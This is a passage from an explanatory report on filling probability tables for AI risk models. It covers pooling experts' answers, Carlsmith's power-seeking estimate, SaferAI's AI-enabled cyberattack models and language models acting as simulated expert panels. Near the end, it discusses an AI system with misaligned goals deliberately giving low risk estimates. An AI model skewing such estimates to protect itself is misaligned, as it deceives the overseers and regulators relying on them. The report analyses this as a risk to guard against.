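Averaging the answers separately combines Expert 2's high probability of harm with Expert 1's high probability of the cause, though neither expert holds both views. It can also make the estimate too low. If Expert 1 had said 0.9 and 0.9, and Expert 2 had said 0.1 and 0.01, the averages would be the same and would again give 22.8%, but the experts' own results would be 81% and 0.1%, which average 40.6%.

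A panel on AI risk could show either pattern. People who expect systems to have misaligned goals may also expect those goals to be deadly, in which case row averages are too low. But Expert 1 may use "misaligned goals" to mean any unwanted behaviour, while Expert 2 means only a deliberate plan to seize power. Because the broad event is likely but mostly harmless and the narrow one is rare but dangerous, row averages are then too high until the modeller sets a single definition.

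It is possible to pool the rows correctly by weighting each expert's answer by the probability that expert gave to the row's conditions. For the original pair of experts, the pooled probability of the effect given the cause is

(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.099

and 0.5 × 0.099 is 4.95%, the average of their results.

In a larger network, averaging the experts' models makes the diagram wrong. Suppose Expert 1 gives both M and U a probability of 90%, Expert 2 gives both 10%, and both experts consider M and U independent. In the pooled model, U has a probability of 50%, which rises to 82% if M is true, because M is evidence for Expert 1, who also considers U likely. The pooled model would need an arrow between M and U that neither expert would draw.

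Calculating a total from each expert's own network and then pooling the totals is simpler, but it requires every expert to fill in every table. Few people could do that for a model that covers both cyberattacks and misaligned goals. Predd and colleagues designed their method partly for experts who skip questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* states the underlying principle, which is to find the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from all the panel's answers. For large sets of logically connected events, even checking whether the answers are coherent can take too much computation, so the analyst may have to approximate.

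A modeller without such software can let each specialist fill in only the tables they know about, then average the answers to each table, provided that people's answers to different tables are unrelated. If the answers are related, the same people should fill in all the related tables, and the calculation should keep each person's answers together. Some models of AI-enabled cyberattacks keep them together by drawing one expert at a time.

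## How have AI risk models filled their tables so far?

Three groups of modellers have needed conditional probabilities for AI risk, and none asked experts to fill a large table. Carlsmith and SaferAI both treat harm as a series of steps that must all succeed, so experts judge only a few rows of a table. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a network with interacting causes but has not yet added elicited numbers.

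### Carlsmith's six numbers

In 2021, Carlsmith published an estimate of the probability that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He supplied every number himself. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic position | 65% | 65% |
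| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems with sound goals are much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

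Carlsmith accounts for interactions between premises only by conditioning each premise on the earlier ones. If the same facts make several premises more likely, the later percentages should already reflect this, as long as he assumed the earlier premises when he judged the later ones.

In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five numbers by about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74% or from 40% to 46%, would be enough to double the total. Small changes to the individual probabilities can therefore change the total a lot, and the new total alone doesn't show which premises he reconsidered.

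Other modellers have avoided exact numbers. A 2025 framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and co-authors, which Murray and colleagues summarise, multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. Assessors place likelihoods in wide bands of odds. The wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but multiplying them compounds the imprecision. If the top of each of the three bands were ten times its bottom, the highest possible product would be 1,000 times the lowest.

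### Four factors and a benchmark

SaferAI published nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in December 2025. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. The team chose scenarios that were realistic, had often occurred in the past and gave AI a chance to make a difference. Each model calculates

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

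For each factor, the team first set a baseline, the value in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. It took these figures from incident statistics, case studies and reports by security companies and police. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the reviewer's changes, so a baseline may reflect one person's view of patchy data.

The factors then need values for attackers who do have useful AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the parent representing AI capability is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. SaferAI used Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. It picked five tasks from each and ranked them by difficulty. The parent's state is the hardest task an AI system can solve. An expert therefore answers questions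 of the form "If attackers had an AI system that could solve this task and every easier one, how likely would this step be to succeed?"

The following numbers are invented, with three levels of capability above the baseline instead of five.

| Hardest task the AI system can solve | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Step 3, given step 2 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
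| Easy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.156 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.245 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.448 |

With the hard task solved, an attempt is 3.7 times as likely to succeed as at the baseline. Suppose the number of attackers also rises from 100 to 150, their yearly attempts from 5 to 8, and the damage per success from $200,000 to $250,000. Expected damage then grows about elevenfold, from $12 million to $134 million a year, although no single factor grows fourfold.

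Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent once the benchmark score is fixed. That may be wrong. If AI draws in new attackers, they may be less skilled than the existing ones and succeed less often. The total would then be too high if an expert estimated the success rate with today's attackers in mind.

When a table conditions on a benchmark, experts don't have to give new estimates each time a company releases an AI system. An analyst tests the system and reads off the matching row. But the table has no row for a system whose abilities go well beyond the benchmark's hardest task, and no exact row for one that solves a hard task but fails an easier one.

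The ranking of tasks is uncertain too. For Cybench, the team ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team took on each one. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team combined four rankings made with language models and had a cybersecurity expert check some of them. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, which matters for several of the scenarios. SaferAI acknowledges this gap and assumes the scores still give some indication.

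### Conditioning on the previous step

SaferAI listed the steps of an attack using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue, which sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives. It rejected attack trees drawn for one specific computer network because they would represent other networks badly, have little data behind them, and require more expert estimates than anyone could collect. SaferAI also left out ATT&CK objectives where failure would not clearly stop the attack.

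The overall probability of success follows from the product rule:

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

The experts, however, condition each step only on the one before it. This gives the same overall probability as conditioning on all the earlier steps if success at a step implies success at every earlier one, or if the earlier steps don't affect the probability of the next step once the latest one has succeeded. The SaferAI paper argues that the shortcut works because an attack fails if any step fails, but that alone guarantees neither condition.

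Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all targets have weak defences. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 against these targets and 0.3 against the rest. One success raises the probability that the target has weak defences from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. The third step therefore succeeds with probability 0.84 if we know that both earlier steps succeeded, but 0.75 if we know only that the second did.

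| Number of steps | Conditioning on all earlier steps | Conditioning on the previous step only | Ignoring all dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

For three steps, the shortcut's estimate is about a tenth too low. For ten steps, it is too low by a factor of almost four, although it is still much better than ignoring the dependence. As SaferAI notes, the benchmark score accounts for some of the dependence, because a capable AI system helps with many steps at once. It does not account for dependence that comes from the target's defences.

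In practice, an expert who pictures an attacker who has "got this far" probably assumes that every earlier step has succeeded, in which case the answer is the right one to use in the product. The question should state this assumption, since another expert may take the wording literally.

Each objective also gets a single number, even if the attacker has to achieve it several times. Suppose the attacker has to achieve an objective three times, with a probability of 0.8 the first time and 0.95 each later time, when they can reuse a method that worked. The probability of achieving it all three times is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.72. An expert who considers only the first time would answer 0.8, and one who uses 0.8 all three times would answer 0.51. SaferAI accepted this loss of accuracy to keep the questions simple.

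### AND, OR and CHOICE

When several techniques can reach an objective, SaferAI splits the objective into techniques only where this helps, for example when AI makes a bigger difference to one than to another. It then combines the techniques by one of three rules. The table shows each rule applied to two techniques with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3.

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
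|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both techniques | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.65 |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | Average, weighted by how often attackers choose each | 0.40 if they choose equally often |

The OR rule is a noisy-OR gate without a leak, so it assumes that the causes act independently. If the same defence tends to stop both techniques, they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where they always do, AND gives 0.30 and OR gives 0.50. Treating related techniques as independent therefore makes AND too low and OR too high, and if a model uses both rules, its errors partly cancel by luck.

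CHOICE requires a judgement about how attackers choose between the techniques. It doesn't require independence, because the attacker never tries both. An attacker who knows which technique is better will always pick it, and the result is 0.50 instead of 0.40. AI could also change the result by helping attackers choose better, even if it improved neither technique.

### Questions the network cannot answer

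If a step depends on the previous step and on five levels of capability, its table has ten rows. The experts fill in only the five rows where the previous step succeeded. Nobody estimates the five where it failed, because they don't affect the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

In Carlsmith's argument, a false premise makes every later one false, so the probabilities in the missing rows are zero. SaferAI's missing rows are unknown, because an attacker who fails at one objective may still achieve another. Without those rows, the network doesn't determine the overall probability of a later step, or the probability that an earlier step succeeded given that a later one did. The paper calls the network "somewhat underparameterized" for this reason.

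A defender who detects a late step of an attack might want to know which earlier steps have probably worked, to decide where to look. The invented table for C allowed this backward reasoning because an expert had filled in all eight rows. SaferAI's network allows such reasoning only about the benchmark score. With a prior probability for each level of capability, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a successful attacker had a highly capable AI system.

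### The panel of nine

SaferAI asked human experts about only one of the nine models, the one on ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts with a record in the field or in similar studies, and nine took part. Because about four in five declined, the participants may differ from the profession in unmeasured ways, such as how much they worry about AI.

The model has ten factors, and each depends on five benchmark tasks, so each expert gave 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers per estimate, or 200 per round. At the cancer specialists' pace, an expert could give 200 numbers in under an hour and a half. The study took weeks or months of part-time work because the experts also wrote down their reasons and answered a second time after an online discussion led by superforecasters. If each row also needed five estimates, the eight-row table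 for C would need 40 per round, and a table with ten yes-or-no parents would need 5,120.

To save effort, SaferAI did not ask about any factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more. This is sensible because the probability of such a factor can rise by at most 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). But if a model left out three factors with baselines of 85% and AI made all of them certain, the true probability of success would be 1.63 times the calculated one.

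Two experts gave answers that looked odd. One gave a value a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders the attackers, and the team concluded that this expert had probably overlooked the baseline. If the other eight experts had all said twice the baseline, this answer would have lowered the group's average from 2.0 to 1.8 times the baseline. An interviewer could print the baseline beside each question and ask for a reason whenever an answer falls below it.

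Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks of one factor. This breaks the pattern that harder tasks go with larger effects, but it is not necessarily a mistake, because an expert who thinks a benchmark is irrelevant to a factor should give the same estimate for every task.

The team also checked whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's mean. A score of 1 would mean that the wider an expert's range, the further their best guess was from the mean. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. SaferAI calls this measure "coherence to consensus", but it doesn't measure whether the estimates obey the rules of probability or how far the experts agreed.

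SaferAI takes a low score as a sign that an expert may be systematically overconfident or underconfident. This inference is shaky because an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be both confident and far from the group. A high score can also result from mixing quantities of different sizes. Ranges and distances are both larger for quantities in the thousands than for probabilities, so combining the two produces a correlation unless the analyst rescales them.

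The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, so an estimate of 0.4 can grow at most two and a half times, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Either way, the quantities deserve more of the experts' time than the steps of the attack do.

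The experts saw all the task descriptions together. SaferAI suggests that this may have led them to give steadily rising answers, which would make their answers look more consistent than their beliefs are. The estimates also rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench ones. SaferAI can't tell whether this is because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

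### From the answers to a total

An expert's best guess is usually the value they consider most likely, the mode. Multiplying the modes of several factors does not give the most likely total or the average total. SaferAI therefore fits a curve to each answer, so that the curve peaks at the best guess and matches the expert's range and confidence. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution. For quantities it uses a PERT distribution, a version of the same curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, whose mean is

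mean = (a + 4 × mode + b) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's curve for the damage from one attack runs from $1 million to $15 million, with a best guess (the mode) of $2 million. The mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 15) ÷ 6 = $4 million, twice the best guess. If the maximum were $3 million instead, the mean would be $2 million. The mean therefore depends on the range as well as the best guess, and an expert who gives too narrow a range can unintentionally lower the expected damage.

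This effect appeared in SaferAI's own results. Language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity specialists supplied the AI-dependent numbers for the other eight scenarios. Expected damage was higher with the AI systems available in October 2025 than at the baseline in seven of the nine risk models. It was lower in the other two, which covered espionage by a top-level state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could get in attackers' way, but the fall was also partly a product of the elicitation method, because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which pulled the averages down.

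The computer then repeatedly picks one expert, each with equal probability, draws a random value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. No single factor dominated the increase across the nine scenarios. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions and hopes that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

### The Berkeley phishing network

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues published a small network for phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into revealing information or opening a harmful link. One parent node describes how well AI writes, another describes the email filter, and the final event is that an employee opens a malicious email. They described candidate events and sources of evidence, but the network is only an illustration, and no panel has filled in its tables.

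Even a modest version would need a lot of numbers. One of its variables, the increase in phishing volume, has four states. If it had two parents with four states each, say the availability of AI tools and the quality of detection, its table would need three numbers for each of the 16 combinations of parent states, or 48 in total. The later workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues lists the exponential growth of the tables as a limitation of this approach.

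The network also includes defences, which SaferAI's models mostly treat as fixed. Better AI writing raises the probability that an employee opens a malicious email, and better filtering lowers it. The modeller would therefore need either the full table or a gate that allows opposing influences, such as the DeMorgan gate.

Researchers can measure some rows of a table for phishing, unlike one for catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in emails that AI had researched and written without human help. Emails by human experts did about as well, and ordinary phishing emails reached 12%. The 54% and the 12% could go straight into a table. In the same study, a language model recognised 97.25% of phishing emails. If a filter worked that well, and the emails it missed were as persuasive as the rest, the click rate for AI-written emails would fall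 to 0.0275 × 0.54, or 1.5%. But the most persuasive emails may be the ones that slip through, so someone would still have to measure or judge the row for AI-written emails with a filter in place.

Measured rows also show how quickly a judgement can become outdated. In a 2022 model that the Berkeley team cites, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. By 2024, the experiment had found that AI matched the experts at a click rate of 54%.

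Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's answer as a number of imaginary cases. For example, an expert might give a row a probability of 0.20 with enough confidence for it to count as ten cases, two of which had the effect. If investigators later record 40 real cases, four of which had the effect, the new probability is (2 + 4) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.12. This avoids the zeros that counting alone produces for rare events. Most rows in a catastrophe table would have no real cases, so they would keep the expert's number indefinitely.

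Turning a test result into a row of the table is harder. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method converts an evaluation of an AI system into a probability. SaferAI asked experts to make the conversion, task by task. The Berkeley team hasn't yet chosen among the protocols it mentions, and expects gathering the numbers to take more work than drawing the network.

### Correlations that nobody has modelled

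Members of both teams took part in a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling, which led to a 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues. One problem they describe, separate from the size of the tables, is that each number in a model is uncertain and the errors may be correlated. If experts underestimate how much AI helps with one step of an attack, they have probably underestimated how much it helps with the others.

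A model with n uncertain numbers has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might be correlated, so five numbers have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Most current models assume that none of these pairs are correlated, and the workshop paper finds that this assumption is rarely justified.

Correlation between uncertainties can have a large effect on the estimate for a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the five uncertainties are independent, the expected probability that all the steps succeed is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If they are perfectly correlated, so the probabilities are all 0.2 or all 0.8, it is (0.2⁵ + 0.8⁵) ÷ 2, or 16.4%. Each expert's range for each step would be the same in both cases.

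SaferAI's method of drawing one expert at a time captures some of this because it keeps each expert's numbers together. An expert who thinks AI is a powerful tool for attackers, for example, will tend to give high numbers throughout. But the four answers an expert gives about one factor don't show whether an error there would accompany an error elsewhere.

Asking experts about every pair of steps is not a promising remedy. The workshop paper warns that the extra numbers may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, and it recommends keeping models small. Adding a shared parent, an event that all the steps depend on, takes fewer numbers. In the five-step example, a single yes-or-no event, "AI is much better at this than experts think", could account for the whole correlation. This takes 11 numbers, one for the event and two for each step, compared with 15 for five averages and ten correlations.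 With ten steps, the counts are 21 and 55. The benchmark score in SaferAI's models is a parent of this kind, but it doesn't cover errors in how experts translate a given score into real attacks.

Workshop participants also doubted that finer detail was worth adding when the evidence is poor, because the results then depend heavily on weakly supported assumptions. They expected the field to need several models. A model used to decide whether a risk exceeds a limit has to get the total right, while one used to compare safeguards has to get the causes right. Two models could give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, and that agreement would still be useful.

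These suggestions are easier to follow for cyberattacks than for a catastrophe like C. Cybersecurity has ATT&CK, a shared list of steps that modellers can use to build comparable questions. The workshop paper finds no equivalent for biological attacks, large-scale manipulation or loss of control over AI systems. Modellers in those areas must first agree on the steps with their experts, and two teams that choose different steps will have no common rows to compare.

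## Can language models supply the numbers?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. SaferAI used them to supply the numbers for the eight cyberattack models that its human panel did not cover. A program can ask a language model about all 1,024 rows of a table with ten yes-or-no parents without a break, so the size of the table matters much less than it does with human experts.

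Researchers have tried three ways of getting the numbers from a language model. The model can turn an author's written argument into a network, estimate table entries from what it learned in training, or answer as a panel of imaginary experts.

### Turning a written argument into a network

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that extracts a Bayesian network from a text in two stages:

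1. A language model lists the claims in the text and indents each cause beneath its effect. A person can check this outline before any numbers appear.
2. A program turns the outline into one question for each table entry. The language model answers with the author's own figures where the text gives them and infers the rest.

A short test text about wet grass said that when it rains, "we usually don't run the sprinkler". The system turned this into a 1% probability that the sprinkler runs when it rains, although 20% would fit the sentence just as well. The example is standard in textbooks, so the 1% may come from the model's training rather than the sentence.

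Meyer then applied the system to Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. It produced 23 events, 29 arrows and more than 100 probability questions. Carlsmith's argument rests on six probabilities, so the language model had to infer most of the answers, and the resulting network mixes Carlsmith's views with the model's inferences. Meyer wants to compare the views of different authors, but if the same model fills the gaps in every network, the authors will seem to agree more than they do.

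One printed excerpt contains a contradiction. It gives a 20.8% probability that humanity permanently loses power, a 95% probability of existential catastrophe if that happens, and zero otherwise. These figures imply a 19.8% probability of catastrophe, but the excerpt gives 5%. The 20.8% is the product of Carlsmith's first three premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40), so the language model seems to have assigned it to the wrong event. A coherence check would catch this, and Meyer expects a future version to include one.

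The system fills any missing probability with the most uncertain value, which is 50% for a yes-or-no event. Meyer calls this conservative, but it is far too high for a rare event. In the invented example, entering 50% in the row for G alone would raise the total from 4.05% to 15.2%.

To check the output, two people independently extracted networks from Carlsmith's paper and one other. Meyer reports high agreement on the main chain of causes and less on minor factors, and says the system's probabilities fell within the range of the human readings. Meyer calls the validation preliminary. The thesis gives no agreement scores, and two readers are few for establishing a range. Meyer's estimate that the system did in minutes what might take an expert days is easier to accept.

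### Filling tables from general knowledge

A language model may also know enough about a subject to fill in a table without drawing on an author's text. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 published networks from fields such as medicine and engineering. The researchers gave eight language models each network's diagram and a short description of its events, but not its tables.

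They asked for each row's probabilities either all at once or one state at a time. When they asked about states separately, they rescaled the answers to add up to one, so 0.9 for "true" and 0.3 for "false" would become 0.75 and 0.25. Asking separately worked better for seven of the eight models.

The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far each filled network was from the original. The best simple alternative was a table that gives every state in a row the same probability. Both ways of asking beat it for all the models that answer without long intermediate reasoning, and the difference was significant for the strongest of these, GPT-4o (p < 0.01). When the researchers randomly swapped the event names, the answers were barely better than random numbers, which shows that the models were using the content of the questions.

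A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word. The probabilities assigned to the word "true" did worse than random numbers as estimates of the event's probability.

The models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer, did worse than comparable models that don't. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for population statistics with 95% ranges. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning also brought no consistent gain there. Web search made the accurate models worse and helped some of the others a little.

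For a rare event, equal probabilities are a very weak baseline. Suppose the true entry is 0.2%, as in the row for G alone, and a language model answers 5%. That estimate is 25 times too high, yet its divergence is 94% smaller than that of a 50% answer. A model could therefore beat the baseline in every row of a catastrophe table and still overstate the total many times over. Among the networks with events of four or five states, the language models beat the baselines on all but one, which predicts dust explosions in industrial plants. The subject of that network is closer to an AI catastrophe than the subjects of most of the others.

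Nafar and colleagues acknowledge that the published networks may have been in the models' training data. The collection they drew on also includes tables that experts guessed or researchers made up, so an estimate that matches the original table is not always accurate. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a better benchmark, conditional probabilities calculated from a health survey, and keeps only combinations with at least 100 respondents. This minimum makes the benchmark reliable but excludes the rare combinations that a catastrophe model depends on.

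### Combining the answers with data

Nafar and colleagues also treated the language model's answer as a number of imaginary cases and added recorded cases to them, as the Berkeley team suggested doing with human experts' answers. They drew the recorded cases from the original networks. With only three recorded cases, the combined tables were closer to the originals than tables learned from 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, tables learned from the cases alone were best. They also tested networks that sort cases into categories, such as whether a passenger survived the *Titanic*. With ten training cases, adding GPT-4o's answers raised the average score on nine datasets from 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. With all the training data, the scores were 0.71 and 0.72, a difference that could be chance.

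Much of the benefit comes from rows with no data. Even with 1,000 cases, unlikely combinations of parent values rarely occur, and Nafar and colleagues attribute the continued improvement to those rows. The dangerous rows of an AI catastrophe table have no recorded cases, so no data would correct the language model's answers in those rows.

Someone also has to choose how many imaginary cases the answer should count as. The language model could instead give a distribution over the possible values, whose width shows how much weight to give the answer. Nafar and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that do this for other kinds of statistical model. AutoElicit, by Alexander Capstick and co-authors, obtains distributions for the parameters of a linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of factors. David Selby and co-authors asked for distributions of individual quantities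 and found that the answers sometimes improved later analysis. A table entry could take a beta distribution in the same way. For example, an answer of 0.20 that counts as ten cases is the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8. But this helps only if the widths are reliable, and evidence from simulated panels suggests they often aren't.

Other researchers have begun to use language models' answers in working networks. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) proposes a method for healthcare operations, where data are scarce and experts' time is expensive. *ANCHOR* (2026) prompts a language model directly for the conditional probabilities and starts from equal probabilities for the two outcomes. A 50% starting probability would be much too high for a catastrophe. Evidence ten times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise would raise the probability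 of catastrophe from 50% to 91%, but from the invented example's 4.05% to only about 30%.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI wrote five personas, descriptions of imaginary cybersecurity experts, and gave each one to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt included the baseline for the factor being estimated and instructions to break the benchmark task into steps, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied and then give final numbers. A second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve the results, so the team used only one. A human expert reviewed every value.

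The human and simulated panels both estimated the ransomware scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

The agreement on probabilities is limited evidence, because both panels saw the same baseline and probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, have less room to differ than quantities. The gap in quantities matters more because three of the four factors in SaferAI's formula are quantities. If the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each quantity, their expected damage would be an eighth of the human estimate even with identical probabilities. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger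 than the simulated panel's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

Otter Quarks and co-authors ran validation experiments on the simulated experts in a 2025 companion study. According to SaferAI, the simulated experts in these experiments also agreed with the more conservative human experts. SaferAI therefore warns that its totals for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did, and they sometimes gave a smaller effect for a harder task than for an easier one. A smaller effect for the harder task contradicts the question, which said that the AI system could also solve every easier task. SaferAI suggests that the language model may have responded to how relevant each task was, or judged the difficulty better than the team did. Only the second explanation would justify keeping the answers, and the ranking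 should then change. Otherwise, the analyst can repair the answers by least squares, which replaces 0.50 for the easier task and 0.44 for the harder one with 0.47 for both.

### Testing simulated panels on other questions

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more widely in *Scalable Delphi*. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report, so the two studies aren't fully independent.) Lorenz and Fritz first asked about quantities with known answers. They showed a panel of five personas how well various AI systems had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, then asked it to predict the success rate of a system they had left out. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

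| Source of the prediction | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Average of the other systems | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The panels were clearly better than a simple average, but their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the predictions lost nearly all their accuracy. The panels evidently relied on knowing how capable each named system was, and nobody has comparable knowledge about the rows of a catastrophe table.

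They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help attackers write malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8. Agreement with a single human panel is therefore a loose standard, since another panel might have given quite different answers.

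The second was SaferAI's ransomware study, where the panels again matched human estimates of probabilities more closely than human estimates of counts. They also underestimated the damage per attack. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked for the amount when a victim does pay, but according to their written reasons, four of the five personas on each panel started from the product, $165,000. They had averaged over whether the victim pays, which they should have taken as given. Human experts make the same mistake. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers stayed within 6% of the human median.

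This suggests that simulated panels are useful even to modellers who distrust their numbers. They can test their questions cheaply on a simulated panel before paying human experts, and check the reasons given for signs of a misunderstanding.

The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models estimated about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the panels' answers were closest to the human ones near known values and furthest from them where the most extrapolation was needed, and estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe requires extrapolating a long way.

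The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5.1 and GLM-5, are behind the strongest models of late 2026, and there seem to be no published tests of the newer models on this task. Larger models have done better so far, so newer ones may well fill ordinary tables more accurately. It's less clear that they would do better on events with no precedent, where a lack of evidence, rather than the model, may limit accuracy.

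### Nobody can check the answers

The first objection to using language models to fill in catastrophe tables is that nobody knows the right answers. Lorenz and Fritz reply that an estimator can still be tested on whether it is accurate on similar questions with known answers, and whether its estimates move in the right direction when the evidence changes. A method that fails either test is unfit for use, but passing both doesn't prove that its estimates are right.

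The same objection applies to human experts, but language models are easier to test. Test questions barely check a person's small probabilities because nobody can answer enough of them. If 1,000 independent events each have a probability of 0.1%, the chance that none happens is about 37%. If each has a probability of 1%, that chance is about 0.004%. A language model can answer 1,000 questions about rare accidents in an afternoon, though the answers must not have been in its training data. None of these studies has run such a test.

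### Five personas are not five experts

Expert personas that run on the same language model share its training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the repeated ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panels saw a summary of everyone's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. The choice of language model affects the estimates much more than the choice of persona.

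Shared errors limit what averaging can do. If n estimators are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, the average has

r + (1 − r) ÷ n

times the error variance of a single estimator. With an invented correlation of 0.9, five personas leave 92% of the variance, so the panel is worth about 1.1 independent experts. A hundred personas would still be worth only 1.1.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between different language models. This is better than relying on the final spread, but companies train their models on much of the same text. For AI risk, that text probably includes the published guesses about extinction and the arguments behind them. A modeller who pools a simulated panel with human experts may then count the same few people's opinions twice.

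### AI systems estimating the risk of AI systems

Another objection is that using language models to estimate these probabilities is circular. The table for an AI catastrophe depends on whether AI systems have misaligned goals, and a system with such goals might have a reason to give low estimates. Its estimates would then be least reliable in the case the risk model is meant to warn about.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system giving the estimate has misaligned goals with probability 0.2. It always gives a reassuring answer if its goals are misaligned, and does so half the time if they aren't. A reassuring answer should then raise the probability of misaligned goals from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.33, rather than lower it.

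A language model could underestimate AI risk without scheming. Developers decide how their models talk about the dangers of AI, and they benefit if a risk estimate falls below a regulator's limit. A model also learns from text written before its release, so it may underestimate what newer systems can do. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated smaller increases in risk than the human panel did. These biases could explain the difference, but so could caution about large numbers.

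One reply is that the model making the estimates can be different from the system being assessed. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download and run, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests. An outside team can therefore run a panel on models that the assessed company doesn't control, and compare several developers' models. Human experts can have conflicts of interest too, especially if they work for AI companies.

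People can also check a language model's estimates by reading its reasons. This worked for the ransom question, where the mistake was visible. But when Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons of human and simulated experts into 11 patterns of argument, adding the patterns to the panel and the task explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. Reading the reasons can reveal a misread question, but it would probably not reveal a number that is too low if the reasons look sound.

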